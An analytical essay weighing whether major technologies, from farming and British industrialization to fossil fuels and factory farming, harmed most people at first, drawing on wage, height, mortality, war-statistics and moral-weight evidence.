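Industrialization was fast enough for a person to see it happen, and Britain kept records. The post exaggerates its early reach, claiming that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. Over a third of British *workers* were in industry, but most of them worked in small workshops, in mines, on building sites or at home. Textile mills, the main type of factory, employed about 420,000 people in 1839, or roughly 2 percent of the population. Evidence about factory workers therefore can't show whether most people were harmed.

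Wages are a better guide to how the general population fared, and economic historians have argued about them for decades. *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, 1983) found that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Charles Feinstein, 1998) used new estimates of earnings and prices, allowed for unemployment, dependants and the costs of town life, and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark has since produced a more optimistic series. Much of the disagreement is about prices. Cotton cloth became much cheaper while rents rose, so the result depends on how much of a family's budget a historian assigns to each.

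In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Pay therefore fell by nearly a quarter relative to output per worker, while profits grew as a share of national income. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages grew in line with output. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

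Allen explains the pause in wage growth mainly by a shortage of capital. New machines raised the demand for investment and so the rate of profit, and wages rose quickly only after owners had saved and invested enough of those profits. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on workers' lack of power. The early machines replaced skilled workers, who had no vote and little right to organize. If capital was scarce, higher wages in 1820 might have reduced investment and made the next generation wait longer for gains, but if the problem was workers' lack of power, reform could have ended the pause earlier with little harm to anyone later.

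Even on the pessimists' figures, the average worker did not become poorer, but a gain of 12 percent over two generations is small enough for other changes to cancel it. Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' testimony about what they were doing at a given hour to show that people worked considerably longer in 1830 than in 1760. Some workers also did much worse than the average. The weekly earnings of handloom cotton weavers, who numbered more than 200,000 in the 1820s, fell by more than half in the first three decades of the century.

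The evidence on heights looks worse than the evidence on wages. Using military records, Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that the average height of British men rose for some decades, then fell among those born towards the middle of the 19th century. John Komlos used much the same records but thought the decline had begun in the late 18th century. Both findings may partly reflect who joined the army. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz (2017) point out that when civilian jobs pay better, healthier and taller men have less reason to enlist, so recruits can become shorter even if the population does not.

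The strongest evidence of harm comes from the towns. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was 26 years in Liverpool and 45 in rural Surrey. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimate that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. In England as a whole, life expectancy rose from the mid-thirties in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then hardly changed for almost fifty years.

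Some of that stagnation came from people moving to towns. For example, if life expectancy stayed at 45 in the country and 30 in towns, a rise in the urban share of the population from 20 to 50 percent would lower the average from 42 to 37.5. Adults who moved for better pay may have thought the risk worth taking, but most of the deaths were among their small children, who had no say in the move.

Industry may not explain the whole rise in urban deaths either. Romola Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and Mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose from about 1830 in many kinds of places, including rural ones. She links this rise to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever that declined after about 1870. On her account, factories contributed less to the high mortality of small children in the middle of the century than Szreter and Mooney's figures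 suggest.

A fair estimate of the harm done by early industrialization also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. England's population more than doubled between the 1780s and 1851. In earlier centuries, growth like that had tended to push wages down, so keeping them level may have been an achievement. Optimists have used this argument since T. S. Ashton made it in the 1940s. It has merit, though industrial jobs probably caused some of the population growth by letting couples marry earlier.

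The claim that "the vast majority were harmed" is too strong for Britain. Most workers gained very little from sixty years of rising output, while handloom weavers and many families in the big towns lost badly. The transition still did serious harm, and the total would be greater if it included people outside Britain, such as the enslaved workers who grew the mills' cotton.

### Vaccines, electricity and a list from a chatbot

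The author's idea that great changes hurt at first came from farming and industry, so, as the author admits, those cases can't also test it. To widen the sample, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It listed farming, writing, iron, fossil fuels, and, as a single item, electricity, computing and telecommunications. A neutral question about their early effects produced a list of benefits. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most people immediately affected, and this time the answers described negative effects. The author concedes that the second question was leading. The answers show only that someone could argue the point for all five, which is true of many claims.

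The post makes exceptions for vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, which did good from the start and kept doing it. It suggests that refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles belong with them. Its explanation is that "directly good things are good", whereas technologies that change production or coordination, or give some groups new power, tend to benefit the powerful first, often at others' expense. Bicycles had little of this effect because trains had already transformed transport.

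As a slogan, this is nearly circular, since anything that turned out well can count as directly good. But it contains a useful test, because one could ask in advance whether a technology changes who controls land, labour or armed force. The ox-drawn plough changed who controlled these things. According to Morris, it let a family farm two or three times as much land, and inequality grew faster than anything else afterwards. A vaccine, by contrast, protects the person who receives it without giving anyone much control over others.

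One reader objected that even sanitation did harm where it came before better farming or contraception, because more children survived than the land could comfortably feed. That may well have happened in some places, but the reader's conclusion that sanitation caused most of the poverty in today's poor countries needs far more support. Parents whose children survived would also probably not have considered sanitation harmful.

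Electricity fits the post's argument less easily. Another reader argued that electricity and telephones helped people as soon as they were connected and did little harm to those still waiting. The author granted that electrification was arguable but thought it was a much smaller revolution if computing is left out. That may be right, but a rule about the largest changes is hard to test if the ones that went well can be reclassified as small.

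Electricity also came late, as did most of the post's exceptions. They reached societies that were richer, better governed and more used to change than Britain in 1800, let alone a village in 8000 BCE. The good outcomes may be due to the kind of technology or to the kind of society that received it, and we can't tell which from half a dozen cases.

Two readers raised the second possibility. One argued that whole industries now try to foresee change and plan for it, and that this shortens the harmful periods a little. The other compared technology to oil, which has ruined some weakly governed countries and enriched Norway, but had little confidence that today's institutions would secure the better outcome. The author replied that oil is a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had stopped the worst abuses of the industrial revolution.

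There is some evidence that responses have become faster. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, and Britain passed its main Public Health Act in 1875. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. But doctors were warning about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Only a few companies made chlorofluorocarbons, and they were able to develop substitutes. Governments are much slower when the harm is spread out and the product is part of daily life.

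### Can later gains make up for earlier losses?

A weaver who lost her livelihood in 1825 got nothing from the antibiotics of the 1940s. Later gains can outweigh her loss in the overall total, but they can't compensate her, because they went to other people.

People who judge history by total wellbeing do not require that those who lost out be compensated, and they can reach a surprisingly favourable view of farming. Karnofsky cites estimates that the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7000 BCE. If a forager's life was worth 10 units and a farmer's only 6, total wellbeing would still have risen from 40 million units to 60 million, assuming that everyone had become a farmer. Farming would then have been a gain within 3,000 years, even though every person alive was worse off than the foragers had been. Judged by the average life, it would have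 been a loss of 40 percent. The same skeletal evidence is therefore consistent with a loss lasting thousands of years or with hardly any loss, depending on whether additional people count as a benefit.

The standard objection to summing gains and losses is that it treats humanity as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation in return for years of health, because the same person experiences both. Early mill workers endured hardship while other people received the later gains.

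In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to material benefits from advanced technology, not just an opportunity to benefit. A large total benefit can't meet this standard by itself. They give five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where one is born, the shared stock of knowledge behind every invention, and the injustice of the world economy. They don't want to rely on the theory that we must always bring about the best overall result, partly because its critics say it permits unacceptable trade-offs between people.

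They discuss how benefits should spread around the world, not compensation between generations, but some of their reasons apply to both. One is that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. Mill workers contributed directly, and many got very little. The argument is weaker for early farmers, who had no inventor or government to make a claim against.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat universal benefit as a test for the institutions that distribute a technology's gains, not as a veto on the technology, and they allow some people to receive more than others. A veto would be disastrous. If Britain had refused to industrialize until nobody stood to lose, child deaths would have fallen even later, and the children who died in the meantime would also have had grounds for complaint. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who developed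 obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. During that time, mothers and babies died whom the forceps could have saved.

On this test, Britain failed many of its workers between 1780 and 1840. The winners and losers were alive at the same time, and if Allen's figures are roughly right, there were large gains to share. How much could have been shared without hurting later workers depends on which side is right in the dispute about the pause. If profits funded the investment that eventually raised wages, taxing them heavily would have helped one generation partly at the expense of the next.

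Borrowing can solve part of this problem, because it lets people buy protection now and leaves richer people in the future to pay for it. London built its main sewers from 1859 with borrowed money, which ratepayers repaid over the following decades. The same method could have paid for clean water in Liverpool and Manchester in the 1830s. Britain already had experience with borrowing, and was still paying for its debt from the war against Napoleon.

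## The largest harms: war, slavery, farm animals and the living world

Techno-pessimists base much of their case on soldiers who died in war, people who died in slavery and animals on farms. None of them can receive compensation, because a victim must survive the harm and be able to claim for it.

The first of their three arguments is that modern people live at the expense of tortured farm animals, exterminated species and destroyed indigenous peoples, and that these moral atrocities outweigh whatever the winners gained. The second is self-termination, the risk that humanity destroys itself with its own inventions. The third is doubt about whether people are any happier, which surveys cannot settle. Anyone who fully accepts one of these arguments has enough reason to be a pessimist, and someone who partly accepts each can add them together.

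The argument from moral atrocity has the most evidence, because the harms have already happened. But people fought wars and kept slaves long before they had machines, so technology's share of each harm depends on how much of it would have happened without them.

### What weapons added to war

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) puts deaths from the Second World War at about 73 million, or 3 percent of the people then alive, and deaths from the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, in the third century, at 38 million, or 19 percent. Ancient death tolls are doubtful, partly because some rest on tax censuses, whose totals can fall simply because war has scattered the officials who did the counting. Yet even if the true Three Kingdoms toll was only a fifth of the estimate, wars fought without guns contributed to the deaths of a larger share of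 humanity than died in the Second World War.

Industrial technology made killing much faster and spread war over more of the world. The Second World War lasted six years, compared with sixty for the Three Kingdoms period. In the First World War, artillery caused more than half the casualties on the Western Front. The Haber-Bosch process, which enormously increased the food supply, also prolonged that war, because it helped Germany keep firing after Britain's blockade cut off Chilean nitrate.

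Genocide has depended less on advanced technology. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly two million of them by shooting. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Railways and gas chambers made the Holocaust faster and harder to escape, but a regime so set on murder would probably have killed a great many of its victims without them.

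The ocean-going ship was much closer to a necessary cause of the catastrophe in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 55 million people there, about a tenth of humanity, died in the century after 1492, mostly of diseases that Europeans carried. Conquest and forced labour made the epidemics worse, but any contact before modern medicine would probably have started them.

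### Does a long quiet period show that war is declining?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence have declined, and that great powers and rich countries have hardly fought one another since 1945. If he is right, humanity may have outgrown wars like the two world wars. The main objection is that a few rare, very large wars cause most war deaths, so a few decades without one are poor evidence of a lasting decline.

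Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistics of war, found that about 2 percent of wars accounted for 80 percent of the deaths, a result Pinker also cites in *Fooled by Belligerence*. On the spike view, technology's harms should be similarly concentrated, although Richardson studied wars, not technologies. To show how misleading such data can be, Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a similar distribution with the average unchanged. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 cm tall. Someone walking along a line of them would pass so many tiny people in a row that they might think heights had fallen, until they reached the next giant.

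Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They tested whether large wars follow a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate and a long wait makes the next one neither more nor less likely. For the period since 1500, which has better records, the gaps between wars fitted this pattern, and Cirillo and Taleb found no trend. Wars with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent, so a peace like the one after 1945 would be about as likely as not even if nothing had changed.

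Cirillo later wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically. This is slightly too strong, because such a peace is weak evidence of a decline. If the rate of such wars had halved, the chance of a sixty-year gap would have been 72 percent, so the gap makes the odds that the rate halved about 1.4 times higher.

Clauset tested the same idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He kept the year each war began, gave it a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times to produce artificial histories. In the real history, ten large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. In 62 percent of the artificial histories, there was a peace at least as long and as quiet as this later period. Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to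 last another hundred years to become statistically significant. The test therefore can't rule out an improvement now, and he accepts that his results exclude only a dramatic change.

Other researchers have looked for the most likely date of a change in the pattern. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found that a change for the better most likely came around 1950. In Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, Hjort cautions that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) allowed for any number of changes and found them in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. Both world wars fell between the 1910 and 1950 changes, so the 1950 change may mark the end of an unusually violent period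 as much as the start of an unusually peaceful one.

The result also depends on whether researchers count deaths or divide them by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Still, it is reasonable to care about the risk to each person, and more people can die in a war when the population is larger.

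The forum post *No peace in our time?* argues against Cirillo and Taleb using death tolls scaled to today's population. It interprets their work as implying that a war killing the equivalent of ten million people today should occur about every 37 years, and none has occurred since 1945 unless one accepts the highest estimate for Korea. But the 2015 paper gives an average gap of 52 years for wars of that size. At that rate, there is about a 26 percent chance of going seventy years without one, so the scaled figures don't establish a decline either.

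Pinker wrote his reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, before the 2015 paper appeared. He denies extrapolating from the quiet years and points to evidence that doesn't depend on counting wars. Rich countries had cut conscription, spent a smaller share of their income on armies and almost stopped planning to conquer territory. These changes are better evidence than the length of the peace, because they could show, without a century's wait, that the causes of war have weakened. But some of them have since reversed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to take territory, and European countries have been rearming.

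WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in any year since 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from organized violence. *Conflict trends*, an annual survey by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same data source but gives more than 255,000 deaths. Only 1994 and 2021 have been deadlier since the end of the Cold War, according to Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026). But 245,000 deaths are about 3 per 100,000 people, while the Second World War killed roughly 500 per 100,000 in an average year, although that estimate includes more deaths from hunger and disease than the 2025 figure does.

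War may well have become less likely since 1950, but the numbers alone can't prove it. Pinker accepts that wars could become rarer while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive. If the chance of a great war halved but the war would kill ten times as many people, the expected number of deaths would be five times higher.

### The cotton gin and slavery

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. It pulled the seeds out of short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well across most of the American South. A worker could clean about a pound of it a day by hand and about fifty pounds with the machine. From 1790 to 1860, American cotton production rose from about 3,000 bales to about 4 million, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million.

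The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but not in planting or picking it, so it made each field hand more profitable. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older slave states to the cotton country, often breaking up families.

Much of this would have happened without Whitney. British mills wanted cotton, other inventors were working on the same problem, and Hodgen Holmes patented a similar machine in 1796. The better comparison is with a world that had no cheap way to clean short-staple cotton. That world would still have had a great deal of slavery. Traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic, more than two-thirds of them by 1800, and most went to places that grew sugar. But slavery in the United States would probably have been smaller and had less political support, since the northern states were already abolishing it and tobacco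 had become less profitable.

Political and military action ended American slavery, not new machinery. Practical cotton-picking machines didn't reach farms until the 1940s, some eighty years after the Civil War. Abolition may be more secure than peace between states. Pinker argues that slave auctions follow very different statistics from wars, and that nobody expects them to return suddenly and on a massive scale.

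### How useful tools produce harm

Whitney's cotton gin strengthened slavery, though he did not intend it to. It made one step of cotton production cheaper, which raised demand for the whole process, including the steps that enslaved people did by hand.

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in the use of coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total use of coal had risen tenfold because iron became cheaper and people bought much more of it. Greater efficiency raises total use only when demand grows faster than efficiency. If a furnace needs half as much coal per ton, sales of iron must more than double before total coal use goes up.

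Pessimists are wrong when they treat this as a general law. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review of the evidence found that for household heating and driving, extra use usually cancels less than a third of the saving, since people want only so much heat and travel. The pessimists have a stronger case for energy as a whole. New sources have so far mostly added to old ones, and the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, despite the rapid growth of solar power.

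Competition can also make a harmful technology hard to refuse. Suppose a farmer can save ten cents on a dozen eggs by keeping hens in cages. The first farmer to use cages earns more. As others follow, the price of eggs falls by about ten cents, and anyone who still refuses starts to lose money. The farmers end up earning what they earned before, egg buyers gain a little and the hens are much worse off. States face similar pressure to arm, but a state that refuses risks conquest rather than lost income. A rule that binds every competitor can remove the pressure. The European Union imposed such a rule in 2012, when it banned barren battery cages for all its egg producers, but no government can impose one on all the world's armies.

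In other cases, buyers get most of a product's benefit while the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. Leaded petrol gave drivers smoother engines, but everyone near a road breathed the lead. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead exposure killed 5.5 million people through heart disease in 2019. This estimate is about six times the Global Burden of Disease project's figure for the same year, and it covers lead from paint, cookware and batteries as well as petrol. If the higher figure is right, lead kills more people each year than childhood vaccines save, although a child saved from measles gains many more years of life than an adult with heart disease loses.

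The Consilience Project argues that the harms of leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide were typical, except that they were easier to trace. It expects the damage from chemicals to come from the combined effects of hundreds of them, each within its legal limit. If this is right, much of technology's harm is steady and widespread, which counts against the spike view.

The Consilience Project also cites an estimate of 9 million premature deaths a year from pollution. At that rate, pollution would kill about as many people in eight years as the Second World War did. However, more than 3 million of the 9 million deaths come from smoky cooking stoves and unsafe water, which are mostly the result of too little technology. The rest is still an enormous harm, but it doesn't come in spikes, so pollution fits the spike view much less well than war does.

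### Species and climate

*The Worst Inventions*, an essay on the blog Do the Math, judges inventions by whether they promote a mass extinction. Its five worst are farming, writing, money, science and industrial energy. Dadalogue's ranking put writing among the best inventions ever made. The two broadly agree that writing let people store knowledge and build on it, but Dadalogue's ranking measures the benefit to people, while the essay measures the damage that people with more knowledge have done to other species.

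In a mass extinction, most of the world's species disappear. The essay holds that humans before farming came nowhere near causing one, since even a few hundred lost species are a tiny fraction of ten million. This is true of species as a whole, but about two-thirds of the genera of large mammals died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, at least partly because people hunted them. A world without modern technology would therefore not have been safe for wildlife.

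The losses since 1500 are also far short of a mass extinction. In its 2019 assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, counted at least 680 vertebrate species that had gone extinct in that time, or about 1 percent of all vertebrate species. It also estimated that around a million animal and plant species are at risk of extinction, many within decades, so most of this harm may still be to come.

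On land, the main cause is the clearing of wild habitat for crops and pasture, and technology has both reduced and increased the need for it. Fertilizer lets farmers grow the same food on less land, and very little forest would be left if today's population had to live on the crop yields of 1900. But fertilizer also helped the population grow to eight billion, and there would have been much less need to clear land if the population had stayed at its 1900 level. The essay rejects separating an invention's good and bad effects in this way and is concerned only with the net result for living things.

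The harm from climate change also depends on the baseline. Fossil fuels have already warmed the planet by more than 1°C. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) studied 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37 percent of warm-season heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming. A world that had never burned coal or oil would have avoided those deaths, but few people would choose it, because it would also have had far less steel, fertilizer, clean water and medicine.

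A more useful comparison is with a world that burned the same fuels at first but replaced them sooner. France decided in 1974 to build nuclear power stations on a large scale, and about fifteen years later they produced roughly three-quarters of its electricity. If other rich countries had done the same, they could have kept most of the benefits of cheap energy with less warming. Against this baseline, a good part of the harm from climate change comes from political choices about technology rather than from the discovery of fossil fuels.

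### Farm animals and moral weight

Factory farming could be a larger harm than all the others together, or a fairly small one, depending on how much a given amount of an animal's wellbeing counts compared with a human's (its "moral weight").

Factory farming depends on technology. Cheap grain, vitamin supplements and antibiotics let farmers keep thousands of birds in a single shed, and breeders made the birds grow faster. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much, and such fast growth strains their legs and hearts. In 1961 the world's farmed chickens outnumbered its people by less than a billion, but there are now more than three for every person. Without industrial methods, meat would cost more, people would eat less of it, and many of these animals would never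 have existed.

Counts by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for 2022 add up to roughly 33 billion farmed land animals alive at one time, most of them chickens. Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people has a welfare of +1, and that each animal has a welfare of −1 because its life is as bad on its own scale as a human life is good. If an animal's moral weight is *w*, total welfare in billions is 8 − 33*w*, which is negative when *w* is above 8/33, or about 0.24.

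The FAO reports farmed fish by weight, not number. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Including a round figure of 100 billion fish alive at one time, also at −1 each, changes the totals considerably.

| Weight of a land animal | Weight of a fish | Total for people and land animals | Total with fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0001 | +7.9 billion | +7.9 billion |
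| 0.05 | 0.01 | +6.4 billion | +5.4 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | +1.4 billion | −3.6 billion |
| 0.332 | 0.07 | −3.0 billion | −10.0 billion |

The weights in the top row are roughly proportional to numbers of neurons. The weights in the bottom row are close to estimates by Rethink Priorities, a research group that used behaviour and biology to judge how intense the pleasures and pains of different species can be. The group puts a chicken at 0.332, a carp at 0.089 and a salmon at 0.056. The two methods differ by a factor of about a hundred for chickens, and nobody has a way to test which is closer to the truth.

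A weight of 0.332 implies that a year of good life for one person is worth about as much as a year of equally good life for three chickens. Most people would reject that trade, and critics suspect that research on moral weights attracts people who already care a lot about animals. But most people may also be biased, since they eat animals and so have a reason to think that animal suffering matters little. Ordinary intuitions are also inconsistent, since many people value a dog far above a pig, though there is little reason to think that pigs suffer less.

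The tipping point also depends on the assumption of −1. If a farm animal's life is half as bad as that, the tipping point for land animals doubles to 0.48, which is above Rethink Priorities' figure for chickens. Some cattle and sheep that graze outdoors may have lives worth living, which would raise the total.

To estimate technology's net effect, we have to compare these totals with a baseline. Suppose that without modern technology there would be one billion people at +0.5 each and no suffering farm animals. Technology would then have added 7.5 billion units of human welfare, and the tipping point for land animals would be 0.23. But most of that gain comes from there being more people. If we count only the improvement in the lives of 8 billion people, from +0.5 to +1 each, the human gain is 4 billion units and the tipping point drops to 0.12.

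One defender of the pessimist case built a spreadsheet to compare the total value of life in 10,000 BCE with the total today, expecting to show that the change could be positive only if animals were given an extremely low moral weight. The spreadsheet covers people, domestic animals, wild animals and fish, and users can enter their own values for moral weight and quality of life. But the change came out positive for values that seemed reasonable, and the defender concluded that the pessimist case shouldn't rest on utilitarian arithmetic.

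It was honest to report a result that counts against the author's own side, but the method has a flaw. The spreadsheet multiplies population by life expectancy, which doesn't measure welfare per year. Eight billion people live eight billion years of life every year, whether they die at 30 or at 73. A village with 100 births a year has 3,000 inhabitants if people live for 30 years and 6,000 if they live for 60, so the amount of life lived each year doubles. Multiplying each population by life expectancy gives 90,000 and 360,000, an apparent fourfold gain, because it counts the longer lives twice.

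With the spreadsheet's figure of 30 years for early humans, this step makes each person alive today count about 2.4 times as much as one alive in 10,000 BCE, before any difference in quality of life. Applying the same step to animals would distort the comparison further. A broiler chicken lives for about six weeks, so it would count about one six-hundredth as much as a person, before any discount for its species. Yet farmers replace each slaughtered flock with another, so the suffering continues all year.

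## Would a short, high peak be worth an early end?

These totals stop at the present, and they would look different if industrial civilization were about to end, as some critics think it is. They see the industrial age itself as a tall, brief spike, in which people became rich and numerous for a few centuries by using up things they could not replace.

The geologist M. King Hubbert drew the best-known picture of such a peak. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Hubbert (1974) presented a chart of coal, oil and gas extraction over 10,000 years, half of them past and half still to come. The line stays near zero except for a "Washington Monument-like spike" in the middle, and people extract four-fifths of all the fuel within about three centuries. In the encyclopedia article *outlook fuel reserves*, Hubbert (1976) called the fossil-fuel era "ephemeral" but said it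 was responsible for the world's present technological civilization.

### Must civilization fall with its fuel?

Hubbert pointed out that nothing physical can keep doubling for long. If someone puts one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each later square, the board needs 2,000 times the world's 1974 wheat crop. He thought the earth could tolerate only a few tens of doublings of any industrial quantity, and that most of these had already happened. Growth can end in a plateau or a decline. Water power in a region grows until every suitable river has a dam and then stays level, whereas coal production must eventually fall to zero, because people can burn each ton only once.

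Hubbert expected fossil fuel production to peak and then decline, but he thought solar energy could easily meet the world's needs. Sunlight delivers about 120,000 trillion watts to the earth's surface, some 6,000 times the power humanity uses today. Growth would still have to stop, because energy use rising by 2 percent a year would equal all of that sunlight in about 440 years. But a civilization that stopped growing at that level would have reached a plateau.

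Hubbert wrongly expected world oil production to peak around 2000, and he doubted that the United States would ever again match its 1970 output. U.S. output passed that level in 2018, after companies learned to extract oil from shale, and the world still produces more oil than it did in 2000. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* separates the question of how much oil people can recover from whether anyone can predict when it will run out. In Hubbert's model, the predicted date depends on the recoverable amount, which new drilling methods kept raising.

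The mistake does not change the overall picture much. World oil production doubled every ten years until 1970, so each decade used about as much oil as all the earlier ones together. At that pace, twice as much oil would have lasted only about ten years longer. Production has grown more slowly since then, which has lengthened the delay, but even fifty years would hardly show on a chart covering 10,000 years.

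Tom Murphy, the physicist who writes Do the Math, argues that civilization can't level off and keep running on sunlight. Solar panels and wind turbines wear out, and people make them from mined materials. He says renewables need more mined material than fossil fuels do for the same electricity, but this comparison leaves out the fuel itself, and the world mines more than 8 billion tonnes of coal a year. Recycling helps a great deal but doesn't remove the limit. A society that rebuilt its equipment every 30 years, recovered 95 percent of the metal each time and mined nothing new would still have 60 percent of its metal after 300 years, but only 18 percent after 1,000.

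Murphy also doubts that electricity can replace fossil fuels in smelting, long-distance shipping and fertilizer production. It can replace them in at least fertilizer production. Most ammonia factories get their hydrogen from natural gas, but for much of the 20th century a Norwegian company used hydroelectric power to get it from water. This method is rare today because it usually costs more.

Murphy's main objection, though, is to abundant energy of any kind. He argues that people use energy to clear forests and dig up land, so giving up fossil fuels would be like switching to an electric chainsaw to saw off the branch you're standing on. As evidence, he counts extinctions listed on Wikipedia and finds that they rise from 5 per century in the first millennium CE to a rate of 385 per century between 1950 and 1990. Part of the rise comes from better counting, because naturalists have searched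 much harder in recent centuries. The damage is still real, but it doesn't have to grow whenever energy use does. Murphy notes that forest cover in the British Isles had shrunk to 5 percent by 1900. Forests now cover about 13 percent of the United Kingdom, though he could fairly answer that the country imports most of its wood.

He extends the argument to farming, which drains minerals from the soil, lets salt build up in irrigated fields and exposes land to erosion. He thinks only foraging might last, and he is unsure even of that, because foragers helped wipe out many large animals. If he is right, the spike began 10,000 years ago rather than 200.

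The writer John Michael Greer argues mainly from economics in *The End of Progress* (2018). He thinks progress brings diminishing returns. Engineers developed the first steam engines in their spare time with ordinary tools, while nuclear fission took the resources of a few rich states, and sanitation and vaccines did far more good for the money than current medical research does. He also thinks new technology makes it easier for firms to push their costs onto other people and nature. Competition then spreads the practice, as it did with caging hens, until the economy, society or the biosphere breaks down. He concludes that technological progress in a market economy is "self-terminating".

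These two arguments lead to different futures. If each invention brings less benefit than the one before, progress slows and living standards level off. Only the accumulating damage would produce a fall, and that argument assumes that nobody can make firms stop causing it. Governments did make firms phase out chlorofluorocarbons and, very slowly, leaded petrol. Greer answers that rules strict enough to work everywhere would end progress, because complex technologies are profitable only when someone else bears part of the cost. This is plausible for some products, but the measles vaccine is also complex, and it would be worth its price even if its makers paid for all their waste. Greer also allows that a society that gave up technological progress could last indefinitely if it didn't depend on nonrenewable resources.

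Past substitutions give some reason for hope. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat once it had exhausted Chile's nitrate, which farmers used as fertilizer. The first Haber-Bosch factory, which made fertilizer using nitrogen from the air, opened in 1913. Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, up from about 1 percent a decade earlier, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Fossil fuel use will almost certainly turn out to be a spike, but it is much less certain that civilization will fall with it.

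### Three histories

War or disease could also end a civilization early, so the ethical question doesn't depend on the forecast about resources. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought that economic activity inevitably uses up the earth's resources. In his *Minimal Bioeconomic Program*, he wondered whether humanity was destined for a "short, but fiery, exciting and extravagant life" rather than a long, uneventful one.

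Suppose that without advanced technology, a population of 10 million would live at a wellbeing of 1 for a million years, about how long a mammal species typically survives. With it, a population of 10 billion would live at a wellbeing of 2, but humanity would die out after 500 years. In a third scenario, the population of 10 billion also lasts a million years.

| History | People alive | Wellbeing of each | Years | Total wellbeing |
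|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and modest | 10 million | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 trillion |
| Short peak | 10 billion | 2 | 500 | 10 trillion |
| Lasting peak | 10 billion | 2 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 trillion |

The table leaves out animals, whose moral weight could make both peaks much worse.

In population ethics, the total view holds that the value of a history is the sum of the wellbeing in it. On this view, the long, modest history and the short peak are equally good. The peak would be better if it lasted 600 years and worse if it lasted 400. The real industrial era is still well short of breaking even by this measure. People have lived a combined total of roughly 600 billion years since 1800. Ten million foragers would need 60,000 years to live as many, or 120,000 years to match their value if a modern year of life is worth twice as much.

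Someone who ranks histories by average wellbeing gets a different answer, which depends on what they average. Per year of life, the long history averages 1 and the short peak averages 2, so the short peak is better. But the lasting peak also averages 2, which implies that ending early makes a peak no worse. Another method is to average the wellbeing of the people alive in each year, then add up the years. The long history then scores 1 million and the short peak 1,000, because a year with 10 billion people gets no more weight than a year with 10 million.

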